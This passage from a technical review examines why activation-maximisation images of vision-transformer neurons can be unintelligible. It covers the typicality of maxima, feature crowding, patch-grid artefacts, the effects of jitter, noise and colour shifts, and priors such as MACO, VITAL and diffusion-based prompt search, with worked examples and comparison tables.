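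Suppose we could tell the optimiser exactly how natural images vary. In the example with one coarse and one fine pattern, let the two strengths follow independent Gaussian distributions with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. Adding the log-probability of the image to the activation gives the objective

$$c + 2d - \frac{c^2}{200} - 2d^2,$$

which is highest at $c = 100$ and $d = 0.5$. The fine pattern no longer dominates, so a good enough image prior removes the first problem. But the coarse pattern is now at ten standard deviations, far beyond anything in a natural image.

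Zhou and colleagues argue that maximisation has a further problem, which remains even if the activation is moderate. Write $s(x)$ for the activation and $R(x)$ for a penalty with weight $\lambda$. The image that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the peak of the probability distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\big(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big).$$

In a space with many dimensions, the peak of a distribution can be quite unlike nearly all the samples from it.

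Their example is a Gaussian with $d$ independent coordinates (here $d$ is the number of dimensions), each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the point where every coordinate is zero. However, the squared length of a sample is the sum of $d$ squares that average 1 each, so the length of nearly every sample is close to $\sqrt{d}$. Few samples fall near the peak because the region around it has so little volume. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

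$$P\big(\lVert X\rVert \le \alpha\sqrt{d}\big) \le \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(1-\alpha^2)^2}{4}\,d\Big).$$

One patch of ViT-B/16 has 768 colour values, so its typical length is about 28. The probability that a sample lies within half that distance of the peak is below $10^{-46}$. For a whole image of 150,528 values, the typical length is about 388.

If the coordinates are pixel values measured from mid-grey, the distribution's peak is a uniform grey square and every sample is covered in grain. Adding a unit with activation $w \cdot x$ moves the distribution's centre to $w$ without changing its shape, so the optimised image is $w$ alone, while a sample is $w$ plus grain. On average, the samples activate the unit as much as $w$ does. The optimised image therefore leaves out everything that doesn't affect the unit's activation. This is useful for seeing what causes the activation, but the image lacks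 most of what a photograph contains.

Running the optimiser imperfectly doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues prove that an output near the peak misses almost all the typical samples unless its distance from the peak is comparable to $\sqrt{d}$. If several runs from different starting points all end near the same peak, their outputs would be untypical in the same way.

The argument shows that a maximum is untypical, but untypical images can still be intelligible. People read cartoons easily, although cartoons look nothing like typical photographs. The Gaussian example also cannot explain fine noise, because its peak is smoother than its samples. The proof applies to a Gaussian distribution, which natural images do not follow. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated samples as clearer than maxima, but they drew the samples with a generative model of images, which may explain the improvement.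 They tested features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on a DINOv3 image model that they describe as a ResNeXt, a convolutional design. Nobody has shown that typicality explains the unintelligible images of neurons in a ViT.

### The target may mix features

A good image prior can't make a picture coherent if the unit responds to a mixture of unrelated things. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute their unreadable pictures of queries, keys and values to such mixing. They propose that the network stores more than 768 features in vectors of 768 numbers, so each coordinate takes part in several features. The feedforward layer's 3,072 neurons would leave more room to keep features apart. They also suggest that early blocks have fewer features to store, which would explain why the vectors entering the attention layers gave better pictures in those blocks. However, they didn't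 count the features or vary the number of dimensions.

A different explanation is that the coordinates of queries and keys are arbitrary. Attention uses these vectors only through their dot products. For example, a query (3, 1) and a key (2, 1) have a score of 7. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 2.83) and (0.71, 2.12), and the score is still 7. In general,

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q \cdot k$$

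for any rotation $R$. Building $R$ into the weights that produce an attention head's queries and keys would therefore change the coordinates but not the network's behaviour. The same holds for the values, because the matrix that reads them can undo a rotation.

Rotating the pre-activations of feedforward neurons changes the computation, even if we rotate back afterwards, because the GELU acts on each neuron separately. It turns the pre-activations (2, −2) into about (1.95, −0.05). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply the GELU and rotate back, we get about (2.00, −2.00) instead. The neurons therefore form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis.

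The pictures made by Ghiasi and colleagues don't show whether crowding or arbitrary axes is the cause, because the feedforward layer has both more dimensions and a nonlinearity. But some of their other observations favour crowding. They report that the mixing was more extreme in deeper blocks, which is consistent with those blocks storing more features. However, their printed pictures of keys, queries and values show no clear difference between early and deep blocks. If arbitrary axes were the only cause, the vectors entering the early attention layers should also be unintelligible when visualised, but their pictures were roughly readable.

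The number of dimensions can't by itself explain why the images are unintelligible. A neuron's pre-activation is $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is a vector, so it depends on a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. At a single patch, the GELU hardly affects which image maximises the neuron. The readable images of neurons therefore show directions in a space no larger than the one that Ghiasi and colleagues considered too crowded. The results of Yamauchi and colleagues also support this, since maximising sparse autoencoder latents gave the intended class far more often than maximising raw coordinates, although both depend on the same vectors.

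Crowding may still explain why the raw coordinates are poor directions to visualise, since 768 axes are too few for each of several thousand features to have its own. The nonlinearity may explain why the directions that neurons read are better. On this view the two explanations are partly complementary, and it is still unclear how much each contributes.

A direct test would compare the neurons of a feedforward layer with random directions in the same 3,072-dimensional space, which changes the axes but not the number of dimensions. *Feature Visualization* describes a similar comparison for convolutional networks. Random directions often gave readable pictures, but less often than the network's own channels did. This is evidence that the choice of axes matters, but the pictures were judged by eye, and the article notes that earlier work had found no difference.

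Other experiments test whether axes matter without making any pictures:

- *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applies a random rotation to a layer and trains the later layers to undo it. It concludes that the choice of axes matters, but that no single set of axes is necessary for the same accuracy.
- *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that neurons that tend to be active when others are silent score higher on a measure of interpretability. This fits the idea that a nonlinearity singles out the axes, but it is only a correlation.
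- *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares single coordinates with random directions in the vectors that travel between a language model's blocks. It finds a subtle advantage for the coordinates, even though no nonlinearity acts on them one by one. Coordinates without a nonlinearity may therefore not be completely arbitrary after training. The comparison concerns how much information a coordinate carries, however, and an informative coordinate can still mix several features.

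None of these experiments decides between crowding and arbitrary axes as the cause of unreadable pictures from a vision transformer.

### What patches and attention may add

A vision transformer's first step may add a pattern to the optimised image. This step applies the same linear map to every patch, which makes it a convolution whose stride equals the width of its filter. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) illustrates how such a convolution affects the gradient, using a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves across a 16 by 16 image in steps of two pixels. The objective is the sum of the filter's outputs. Each pixel belongs to exactly one window, so the gradient is the filter repeated 64 times. One pixel in four has a gradient of −1 and the others have a gradient of 1, whatever the image shows.

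In ViT-B/16 the windows are 16 pixels wide, and the gradient at each patch is a combination of the same 768 patterns. The combination can differ between patches, so the repetition need not be exact, but it is measurable. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) sums the input gradients of ViTs over many images and finds a clear patch pattern, with greater sensitivity at the centres of patches than at their edges.

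This fits the grid that Zhu and Cangelosi saw in their altered photographs, which was absent or weaker for ResNet50V2, a convolutional network. Their comparison is not quite fair, because they let the transformer's pixels change by up to 0.05 and the convolutional network's by only 0.01. Both results concern changes to photographs or gradients computed on photographs. An image optimised from noise may show less of the grid, especially if random shifts keep moving the image relative to the grid. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) also treats the grid as a distinct source of error, but it studies predictions for individual parts of an image, not optimised images.

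Researchers have measured other artefacts in the vectors inside vision transformers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes unusually long vectors that hold little information about their own patch and tend to occur where the patch closely resembles its neighbours. Adding extra tokens, called registers, makes these vectors less common. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) studies artefacts in which irrelevant background patches receive high scores, and finds that the long vectors are not the root cause. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) traces another pattern, which stays in roughly the same place from image to image, to the position embeddings. The pattern appeared when a network received only position embeddings as input, and was absent from a network without them. Artefacts like these could affect an image optimised for the sum of a neuron's values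 over all patches, but the evidence for them comes from feature maps and attention maps, and nobody has measured their effect on optimised images.

There is even less evidence about global attention. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that it makes their class images diffuse, but they did not test this by restricting attention or comparing otherwise similar networks. The single-patch pictures in *Transformer and Mixer Features* generally stayed within their own patch, so being able to attend to the whole image doesn't by itself spread a picture across it.

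## What noise and random transformations add

The procedure for feedforward neurons raises a neuron's activation on randomly changed copies of the image, never on one fixed image. Leaving aside the penalty for roughness, it approximately solves

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \ \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f(\tau(x))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random change, such as a small shift, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over all the changes that could occur. Fel and colleagues write their own objective in this form. *Feature Visualization* calls the approach transformation robustness. It reports that even small changes seem very effective, especially alongside a penalty on high frequencies, and it traces random shifts, usually called jitter, to *Inceptionism*.

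### What survives a random change

The four-pixel neuron with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), this time with a GELU after the weighted sum, shows how jitter works. Light and dark stripes that match the weights give an activation of 4. If the stripes shift by one pixel, wrapping around at the ends, every light pixel falls on a negative weight. The weighted sum is then −4 and the activation is almost 0. The average activation over the two alignments is only about 2.

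A neuron deep in a network may also respond to a second pattern that gives 3 at either alignment. Optimisation favours the stripes without jitter and the second pattern with it. Jitter thus removes most of the value of fine patterns that depend on exact alignment, including alignment with the patch grid in a vision transformer. Shifts of up to 32 pixels in each direction cover all 16 × 16 = 256 positions that an image can take relative to the grid of ViT-B/16, so a pattern that works at only one of them gains little.

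Jitter doesn't remove a fine texture that activates the neuron wherever it appears. It also penalises sensitivity to exact alignment equally, whether that sensitivity is an artefact or a real property of the neuron.

### Noise blurs the activation function, not the image

Adding Gaussian noise to the image is another random change. If the noise $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and density $\varphi_\sigma$, substituting $u = x + \varepsilon$ gives

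$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \int f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varphi_\sigma(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \int f(u)\,\varphi_\sigma(u-x)\,du.$$

The last integral is $f$ after a Gaussian blur, which is a weighted average of $f$ over the inputs around $x$, with nearby inputs counting most. The optimiser therefore climbs a smoothed version of the activation function, while the image itself stays sharp. *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) calls this blur the generalised Weierstrass transform and notes that it applies to an arbitrary function.

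With a single input variable, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that $f$ has two well-separated peaks, each with the shape of a Gaussian curve of height $h$ and width (standard deviation) $w$. Blurring widens a peak to $\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}$ but preserves the area under it, so its height becomes

$$h\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

Suppose one peak is a spike of height 10 and width 0.05, and the other is a bump of height 3 and width 1. Without noise, the maximum is at the spike. Noise of standard deviation 0.5 lowers the spike to about 1.0 and the bump to about 2.7, so the maximum moves to the bump. This switch happens at a noise level of about 0.16. In an image, a peak can be narrow in many directions at once, and each one lowers the peak by a further factor. If the two peaks have the same widths in two directions instead of one, noise of 0.5 lowers the spike to 0.1 and the bump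 to 2.4.

Noise doesn't change the average activation of a unit that is linear in the pixels, because the average of $w \cdot (x+\varepsilon)$ is $w \cdot x$. One such unit is the earlier example with activation $c + 2d$, which showed why the optimiser favours fine patterns. The optimiser would still add twice as much of the fine pattern as of the coarse one, however strong the noise. Similarly, without the GELU, the four-pixel neuron still has an average activation of 4 when we add noise to the stripes. If we instead blur the stripes by replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbour, again joining the two ends, they become uniform grey and the activation drops to 0.

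Noise therefore works against fine patterns only where the network's response to them is fragile, like the spike. Such fragility is plausible in a deep network, where a response can depend on many small contributions combining precisely. But there is reason to expect shifts and changes of scale to work better, because they can disrupt a fine pattern even when the unit is linear.

### The transformations used on feedforward neurons

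Ghiasi and colleagues apply three random changes, in this order:

| Change | Formula | Random quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | $x_{i,j} \to x_{i+a,\,j+b}$ | shifts $a$ and $b$ of up to 32 pixels either way |
| Colour shift | $x \to \sigma x + \mu$ | for each colour channel, $\mu$ between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ between $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e \approx 2.72$ |
| Noise | $x \to x + \varepsilon$ | a separate Gaussian value for each pixel and channel |

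They call the third change "Gaussian smoothing", which in image processing usually means blurring a picture, but their formula simply adds noise. One of the papers they cite for it, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses noise to build a more robust classifier, which returns whichever class the original classifier is most likely to give for a noisy copy of the input. This smooths the classifier rather than the picture, which agrees with the derivation above.

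In the paper's main text, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but in the appendix the standard deviation starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to 0. The appendix is probably the better guide to what the researchers ran, because it lists the settings in detail. The difference affects what the finished picture represents, because constant noise of 1 would mean maximising a heavily blurred version of the neuron to the end, whereas with noise that falls to 0, the last steps improve the image for the neuron itself.

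A falling noise schedule in effect starts the search on a blurred version of the objective and gradually sharpens it. In the one-dimensional example, the noise drops below 0.16 at around step 270, and the spike becomes the higher peak again. By then the optimiser should be on the slopes of the bump, where the gradient leads to the top of the bump rather than to the spike.

A real image has many thousands of pixels, so there may be a spike close to any point. During the last 100 steps, the noise falls from 0.125 to 0, and the learning rates add up to about 0.5. A pixel whose gradient kept the same sign could therefore move by roughly 0.5 under weak noise, so the schedule alone does not guarantee that fine patterns stay out. Jitter and colour shift continue at full strength to the end, which should help keep them out.

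The noise is added after the colour shift, so its strength relative to the picture depends on $\sigma$. Noise of 0.5 added after scaling by 2.72 is equivalent to noise of 0.18 added before scaling. If the scaling is by 0.37, it is equivalent to noise of 1.36. The eight copies therefore have quite different relative noise levels, even at a single step.

Using several copies is called ensembling. Nobody can calculate a neural network's average activation over random inputs exactly, so the procedure estimates it from samples. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so going from 8 copies to 32 halves the error but takes four times the computation. *Plug-In Inversion* found that more copies gave slightly better pictures, but that one or two were already satisfactory. The comparison was by eye, on class outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is easier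 to visualise than an ordinary network.

### How much each change contributes

Ghiasi and colleagues write that they got the best pictures with all three changes and that the noise helped, but they show no pictures with one of the changes left out. Zhu and Cangelosi didn't test what each of their random transformations contributed either. There appears to be no published ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each one does) for the feedforward neurons of a vision transformer.

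The closest evidence is Fel and colleagues' ablation on the output units of FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. Their method fixes how much of each frequency the image contains. It also adds noise drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1 and enlarges a random crop, on average about a quarter of the image, to full size.

Fel and colleagues scored the pictures in two ways. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the pictures as a group with real photographs, using the features of another classifier. The plausibility score measures how far each picture lies from photographs of its class in the intermediate layers of the network. Lower scores are better on both. They also ran the older method from *Feature Visualization* with and without its ten transformations.

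| Method | FID | Plausibility score | Class score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequencies, crops and noise | 208.1 | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| Fixed frequencies, noise only | 299.2 | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| Fixed frequencies, neither | 324.5 | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| *Feature Visualization*, with transformations | 259.0 | 673.3 | 3.22 |
| *Feature Visualization*, without | 312.5 | 735.9 | 12.4 |

The removals are cumulative, so the third row lacks both crops and noise. Removing the crops worsened FID by 91.1, and then removing the noise worsened it by another 25.3, while the activation more than doubled. The random changes therefore make pictures more plausible but lower their activation, and a picture's high activation does not show that it is good. Fel and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

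Crops and noise lowered the activation by similar amounts, 3.1 and 3.5, but crops increased plausibility far more. One would expect this if many fine patterns act almost linearly on the output, since noise doesn't affect such patterns. Enlarging a crop changes a pattern's position and scale, so a texture that works only at one exact frequency stops working.

There are a few reasons not to read this as a general ranking of crops over noise:

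- The noise was weak. Its standard deviation was about 0.06, and Gaussian noise of that size would lower the spike in the one-dimensional example only from 10 to about 6.5, still well above the bump. Ghiasi and colleagues start at 0.5, although the two papers may scale their pixels differently.
- Fel and colleagues removed the noise only after the crops. Its contribution might have been larger or smaller with the crops still in place.
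- The effect of the noise is not much larger than the variation between experiments. In the paper's main comparison, the full method has an FID of 230.7 on FlexiViT, while in the ablation it has 211.0.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the same ablation with the same interpretation, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

The ranking may also differ for feedforward neurons, because many of them respond to what is in or near a single patch, while an output unit combines information from the whole image. The recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues probably relies more heavily on the random changes, because it optimises pixels directly without fixing the frequencies.

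When random crops average a quarter of the image in size, with a standard deviation of a tenth, the network is almost never given the whole image during optimisation, even though people look at the whole image. Putting a copy of the object in every region can also improve the objective, because each crop then contains one.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024), which exaggerates features in existing photographs instead of starting from noise, shows how crop size affects visualisations of a convolutional network's class outputs. Small crops sharpened details, but using only small crops filled the picture with tiny hallucinated objects. Mixing the full range of crop sizes, with 16 random changes at each step, gave the most balanced results.

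The type of transformation may matter more than the number. Fel and colleagues write that the method from *Feature Visualization* fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations it uses. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared several methods on the class outputs of ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to identify the class in each picture, and also checked whether ViT-L/32 itself recognised the class.

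| Method | Recognised by CLIP | Recognised by ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* method, with crops and noise | 10% | 17% |
| Fixed frequencies, with crops and noise | 18% | 25% |
| *Plug-In Inversion* | 38% | 100% |

For comparison, CLIP recognised 66% of real photographs. *Plug-In Inversion* uses jitter and colour shift and has no explicit model of natural images, so random changes can evidently do much to make pictures recognisable on a vision transformer. But it also builds the picture in stages, from a small central patch outwards, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this staging from that of the colour shift. The method did worse on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, where CLIP recognised only 2% of its pictures, fewer than for either of the other two methods.

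The last column also shows a drawback of optimising for crops. Both crop-based methods explicitly raise the class score, yet ViT-L/32 usually assigned the finished pictures to a different class. One likely reason is that it scored enlarged fragments during optimisation rather than the whole picture.

### Invariances the neuron may lack

Applying noise or random transformations during optimisation favours images that keep the neuron active despite those changes. If the neuron is normally sensitive to such changes, the resulting image misrepresents what it responds to.

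Random colour shifts can remove the gradient that would move a picture towards a neuron's preferred colour. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 1 when the red value of a patch is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the random scaling, a colour shift adds a uniformly random number between −1 and 1 to the red value. For any starting value from −0.4 to 1.4, the result falls in the neuron's range 10% of the time, so the average activation is always 0.1 and the gradient is zero. The red in the finished picture then comes from the starting noise, even though the neuron is very selective about red.

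If a neuron's activation simply rises with the amount of red, its picture would still show that preference, because the random shifts average out to zero. So the colours in these pictures can be meaningful, but they are poor evidence of the exact shade a neuron prefers and can't show that a neuron is indifferent to colour.

*Plug-In Inversion*, which introduced the colour shift, acknowledges that its pictures have unnatural colours and suggests that this is part of why the method works. If realistic colour can't raise the score, the optimiser has to add meaningful shapes instead. In its tests on two ResNet-50s, one of them adversarially trained, colour shift gave better pictures than flips, crops, milder colour changes or random conversion to grey. Those crops kept at least 70% of the image, so the result doesn't conflict with the large effect of much smaller crops on FlexiViT.

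Jitter is less of a problem when the objective sums over all patches. A shift of 32 pixels is only a seventh of the image's width, so the optimised image for a neuron that responds most to sky at the top of a picture would still show sky there.

The same jitter would be misleading if the target were a single patch. It would move the contents of a 16-pixel square completely out of the target patch in about three-quarters of the copies. To keep the neuron active, the optimiser would have to repeat the pattern over an area up to 80 pixels (five patches) wide, even if the neuron responded to only one patch. The pattern's size would then reflect the jitter rather than the neuron. *Feature Visualization* used gentler settings for GoogLeNet, with shifts of up to 16 and then 8 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%.

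One defence of random changes is that many networks learn to ignore them anyway. *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, a web article, constructs images for directions in the final embedding of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained to give similar embeddings to different crops and altered versions of the same image. The article imitates the changes used in training, on the grounds that the model was trained to treat images that differ in these ways as the same. Fel and colleagues similarly found signs that a ViT's responses did not depend on hue, and attributed this to the random colour changes common in training. Their method doesn't shift colours, so it can't have caused this insensitivity to hue.

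This defence is convincing for final embeddings and class outputs, which training makes invariant, but much weaker for neurons inside the network. A classifier's output can stay the same whatever the colour of a car because the network combines one neuron for red cars with another for blue cars, even though both neurons respond to colour. For a neuron in an early or middle block, it is therefore worth making the picture both with and without the colour shift, and measuring how the neuron's activation changes when the photographs that activate it most are recoloured.

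## Constraining the image with statistics or a generative model

Random transformations change how the optimiser scores an image, but they don't rule any image out. The alternative is to build some knowledge of real images into the search, which can range from the usual balance of coarse and fine detail in photographs to a generative model trained on a huge collection of them. *Feature Visualization* describes the choice as a trade-off. Weak assumptions are less likely to add things that merely tend to occur together, but the resulting picture may look unlike any input the network receives in use. Strong assumptions make pictures realistic but reintroduce those misleading correlations.

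### Rescaling the frequencies

The mildest method changes only the direction of each step. In the earlier example of a coarse and a fine pattern, the activation was $f = c + 2d$, and natural images varied by about 10 in $c$ and 0.5 in $d$. Plain gradient ascent moves in the direction (1, 2).

Suppose we measure each pattern in units of its natural variation, with $c = 10u$ and $d = 0.5v$. The activation becomes

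$$f = 10u + v,$$

and its gradient with respect to $(u, v)$ is (10, 1). One unit of $u$ is worth 10 units of $c$, and one unit of $v$ is worth half a unit of $d$, so the step in terms of the original patterns is (100, 0.5). Starting from a blank image, the activation now reaches 10 when $c \approx 9.9$ and $d \approx 0.05$. The coarse pattern is at about its usual strength and the fine one at a tenth of its own.

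This overshoots a little, because the rescaling multiplies each part of the step by the square of its natural variation. The Adam optimiser happens to correct for this by making steps in $u$ and $v$ about equally large, so $c$ and $d$ grow in their natural ratio of 20 to 1. *Feature Visualization* used Adam, with 2,560 steps per image.

For a real image, the optimiser adjusts a set of Fourier coefficients $z$, and the image is

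$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns coefficients into pixels and the fixed weights $w$ are large for low frequencies and small for high ones. *Feature Visualization* treats colour in a similar way. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so it measures their correlations in the training images and rescales the colour space to match.

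Rescaling makes some images quicker to reach, but it doesn't rule out any image or move the maxima. If we subtract a penalty of $(c^2 + d^2)/2$ from the activation, so that the best image has a finite strength, the maximum is at $c = 1$ and $d = 2$ whichever units we use. In the rescaled units, with a step size of 0.01, the coarse pattern reaches its final strength in a single step, while the fine pattern needs 277 steps to get halfway. The image is therefore smooth after 50 steps but mostly fine texture after 2,000. Its smoothness can come from the stopping time rather than from the unit.

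*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this is all that happens in practice. Its images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the optimiser was far from a maximum. But a deep network has many local maxima, and rescaling can also change which one the search reaches. The method is evidently too weak for vision transformers, since the class images in which Fel and colleagues found an excess of high frequencies were made with it.

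### Fixing the strength of every frequency

Fel and colleagues responded with a hard constraint, which they call magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO). A Fourier coefficient has a magnitude $r$, which is the strength of one wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where the crests of that wave fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

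$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, as before. The optimiser takes 256 steps and has half as many numbers to adjust, since the magnitudes are fixed. The method fixes the magnitudes and not the phases because people in experiments on human vision recognised objects mainly by phase.

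In the example with two patterns, the strengths would stay at 10 and 0.5, and the optimiser could choose only the position of the light and dark bands. The highest activation it could reach is 11, of which the fine pattern supplies 1, so fine texture can't dominate however long the optimisation runs.

The drawback of MACO is that every picture has the same spectrum, whatever the unit responds to. If a neuron responds to stripes of one particular width, a picture of only those stripes would have almost all its energy at one frequency and its multiples. MACO has to keep those frequencies and thousands of others at their average strength, so the picture will also contain texture that doesn't help activate the neuron. Fel and colleagues partly address this with a transparency mask, averaging the gradients at each pixel over the optimisation and fading out the areas where they were small. They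 also concede that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a model has learned, including spurious features.

They compared MACO with the rescaling method and with direct optimisation of pixels, using 500 class outputs of a ViT. The two older methods had the benefit of ten kinds of random transformation. The last row of the table gives the average accuracy of six other classifiers at recognising the intended class.

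| Score on ViT class outputs | MACO | Rescaled frequencies | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 |
| FID (lower is better) | 241.68 | 257.81 | 268.59 |
| Recognised by other classifiers | 64% | 40% | – |

The difference in FID is too small to rely on, since MACO's FID on FlexiViT varied by about 20 between two experiments in the same paper. FID also depends on the network that supplies the features. On ViT-L/32, Görgün and colleagues found that MACO had a better FID than the rescaling method with features from a ResNet-50 (281 against 332), but a worse one with features from ViT-L/32 itself (2,319 against 1,983).

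The gap in plausibility scores is much larger, but these scores measure closeness to ImageNet photographs, and MACO takes its spectrum from photographs. Fel and colleagues left generative models out of the benchmark because a learned prior would score well automatically, and the same objection applies to MACO in a weaker form. Recognition by other classifiers is better evidence, because a natural spectrum doesn't by itself make a picture look like a particular class.

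All three scores apply only to class outputs. Fel and colleagues also show MACO images for channels in four blocks of FlexiViT, but they do not measure whether these are better than images from other methods.

### Matching the activations of real images

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, makes a stronger assumption and gives up activation maximisation altogether. It looks for an image whose activations throughout the network are distributed like those of real reference images. For a neuron inside the network, it works as follows:

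1. Cut the training photographs into small patches and resize them. Keep the 50 that activate the neuron most, with no two from the same photograph.
2. Run these references through the network and record the activations of every channel in a few earlier layers.
3. For each channel, sort the values from each reference by size, and average the sorted lists.
4. Start from a random image, sort its own values in each channel, and pair them with the averaged list, lowest with lowest and highest with highest.
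5. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences between the pairs, along with small penalties for roughness and for large pixel values. Repeat with new pairings.

For a class output, the references are simply 50 random photographs of the class.

To see the effect of sorting, suppose a channel has four positions, with values (0, 5, 1, 0) for one reference and (3, 0, 0, 1) for another. Sorted, these become (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 0, 1, 3), and their average is (0, 0, 1, 4). If the current image gives (2, 3, 1, 2.5), a moderate response everywhere, its targets are (0, 4, 0, 1). The optimiser must strengthen the pattern at the second position and remove most of it elsewhere. This counteracts a common fault of activation maximisation, repeating a pattern all over the image.

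The targets specify how much of each pattern the image should contain but not where, so Görgün and colleagues report problems with spatial structure, such as an unrealistic husky from ViT-L/32. Some classes, including the scorpion and the water snake, were not clearly visible.

The larger worry is circularity. Suppose again that the patches that most strongly activate a neuron all show lizards on gravel. Their activations reflect both the lizard and the gravel, so an image that matches them will show both, whichever one the neuron responds to. The image's resemblance to the photographs therefore doesn't confirm what the neuron responds to, because the image was made to match them.

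Relevance weighting is meant to avoid this circularity. Görgün and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the neuron and divides its activation among the earlier units that contributed to it. They multiply each activation by its relevance before matching the distributions. In their example, a neuron in a ResNet-50 responds to animal ears. One earlier channel is active on the ears and another on the background, but only the first has much relevance, so the background largely disappears from the image. How well this works depends on how accurate the relevance scores are, and different ways of computing them can give different results.

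Görgün and colleagues didn't use relevance weighting for their class pictures from vision transformers. In their ResNet-50 example, the picture for "agaric" is a complete mushroom without the weighting, but only the cap and its spores remain when it is applied. They describe this as a trade-off between ease of interpretation and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. The clear class pictures from the transformers may likewise contain parts that the classifier ignores.

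On automatic tests those pictures did extremely well. These are the results for the class outputs of ViT-L/16, with correctly classified photographs for comparison:

| Method | Recognised by CLIP | Recognised by ViT-L/16 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 68% | 99.8% | 126 |
| MACO | 4% | 44% | 947 |
| Rescaled frequencies | 2% | 25% | 991 |
| Real photographs | 65% | – | – |

For ViT-L/32, CLIP recognised 56% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 18% of MACO's. ViT-L/32 itself recognised 90% of VITAL's pictures, which had an FID of 147.

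VITAL's FID is not an independent test, because FID measures how closely activations match those of real photographs, and VITAL more or less optimises that match. The CLIP result is more informative, but it shows only that the pictures look like their class, not that they show what the network uses. On ViT-L/16, CLIP recognised slightly more of the synthetic pictures than of the photographs, perhaps because a picture that averages 50 references is more typical than most of those references.

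In a test on ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues contaminated the references for each class with images from other classes. With 5, 10 and 20 of these images, the share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 61%, 56% and 47%, but ResNet-50 still assigned at least 99.8% of the pictures to the intended class. The references therefore influenced what the pictures showed with almost no effect on how the network classified them. Görgün and colleagues reasonably take the gradual decline as a sign of stability, but the result also means that a picture can contain a good deal that comes from the references and makes no difference to the unit.

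The only automatic scores for units inside the network concern 90 units of ResNet-50. Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly each unit responded to its synthetic pictures and to the 50 real images that activate it most. The probability that a synthetic picture gave the higher activation was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the rescaling method and 0.26 for MACO. Oddly, the two methods that explicitly maximise activation did worse. Their use of enlarged crops may again be the reason. No comparable figures exist for the feedforward neurons of a vision transformer.

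### Searching through prompts

A generative model contains far more detailed assumptions about images than a spectrum or 50 reference images. Early methods used a generator $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and maximised $f(G(z))$ over $z$, so they could produce only images that $G$ can make. Recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

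One way to use such a model is to look for a good prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produces pictures from a text description, so we can search for the description $c$ whose pictures activate the unit most on average:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid c)}\,[s(x)],$$

where $s(x)$ is the unit's activation and $p(x \mid c)$ is the distribution of images that the generator produces for $c$. DiffExplainer, a method from 2024, optimises a "soft" prompt, a few vectors that take the place of words but needn't correspond to any. Gradient ascent works on these vectors as it does on pixels.

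Some of the same researchers then developed a version with readable prompts. In Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, the search runs like this:

1. Write a sentence with blanks in it and place some adjustable vectors in front.
2. Have the language model BERT score every word in its vocabulary for each blank.
3. Choose one word per blank with a method called Gumbel-softmax, which makes a definite choice but still lets gradients pass through.
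4. Give the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion and the resulting image to the classifier.
5. Adjust the vectors so that the target's activation rises.

The gradient reaching the vectors through this long chain was too weak to be much use, so Carnemolla and colleagues also record which words have led to the best average activation and train the vectors to favour them. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class. The experiments are on image classifiers, mostly their class outputs and the units just before those outputs.

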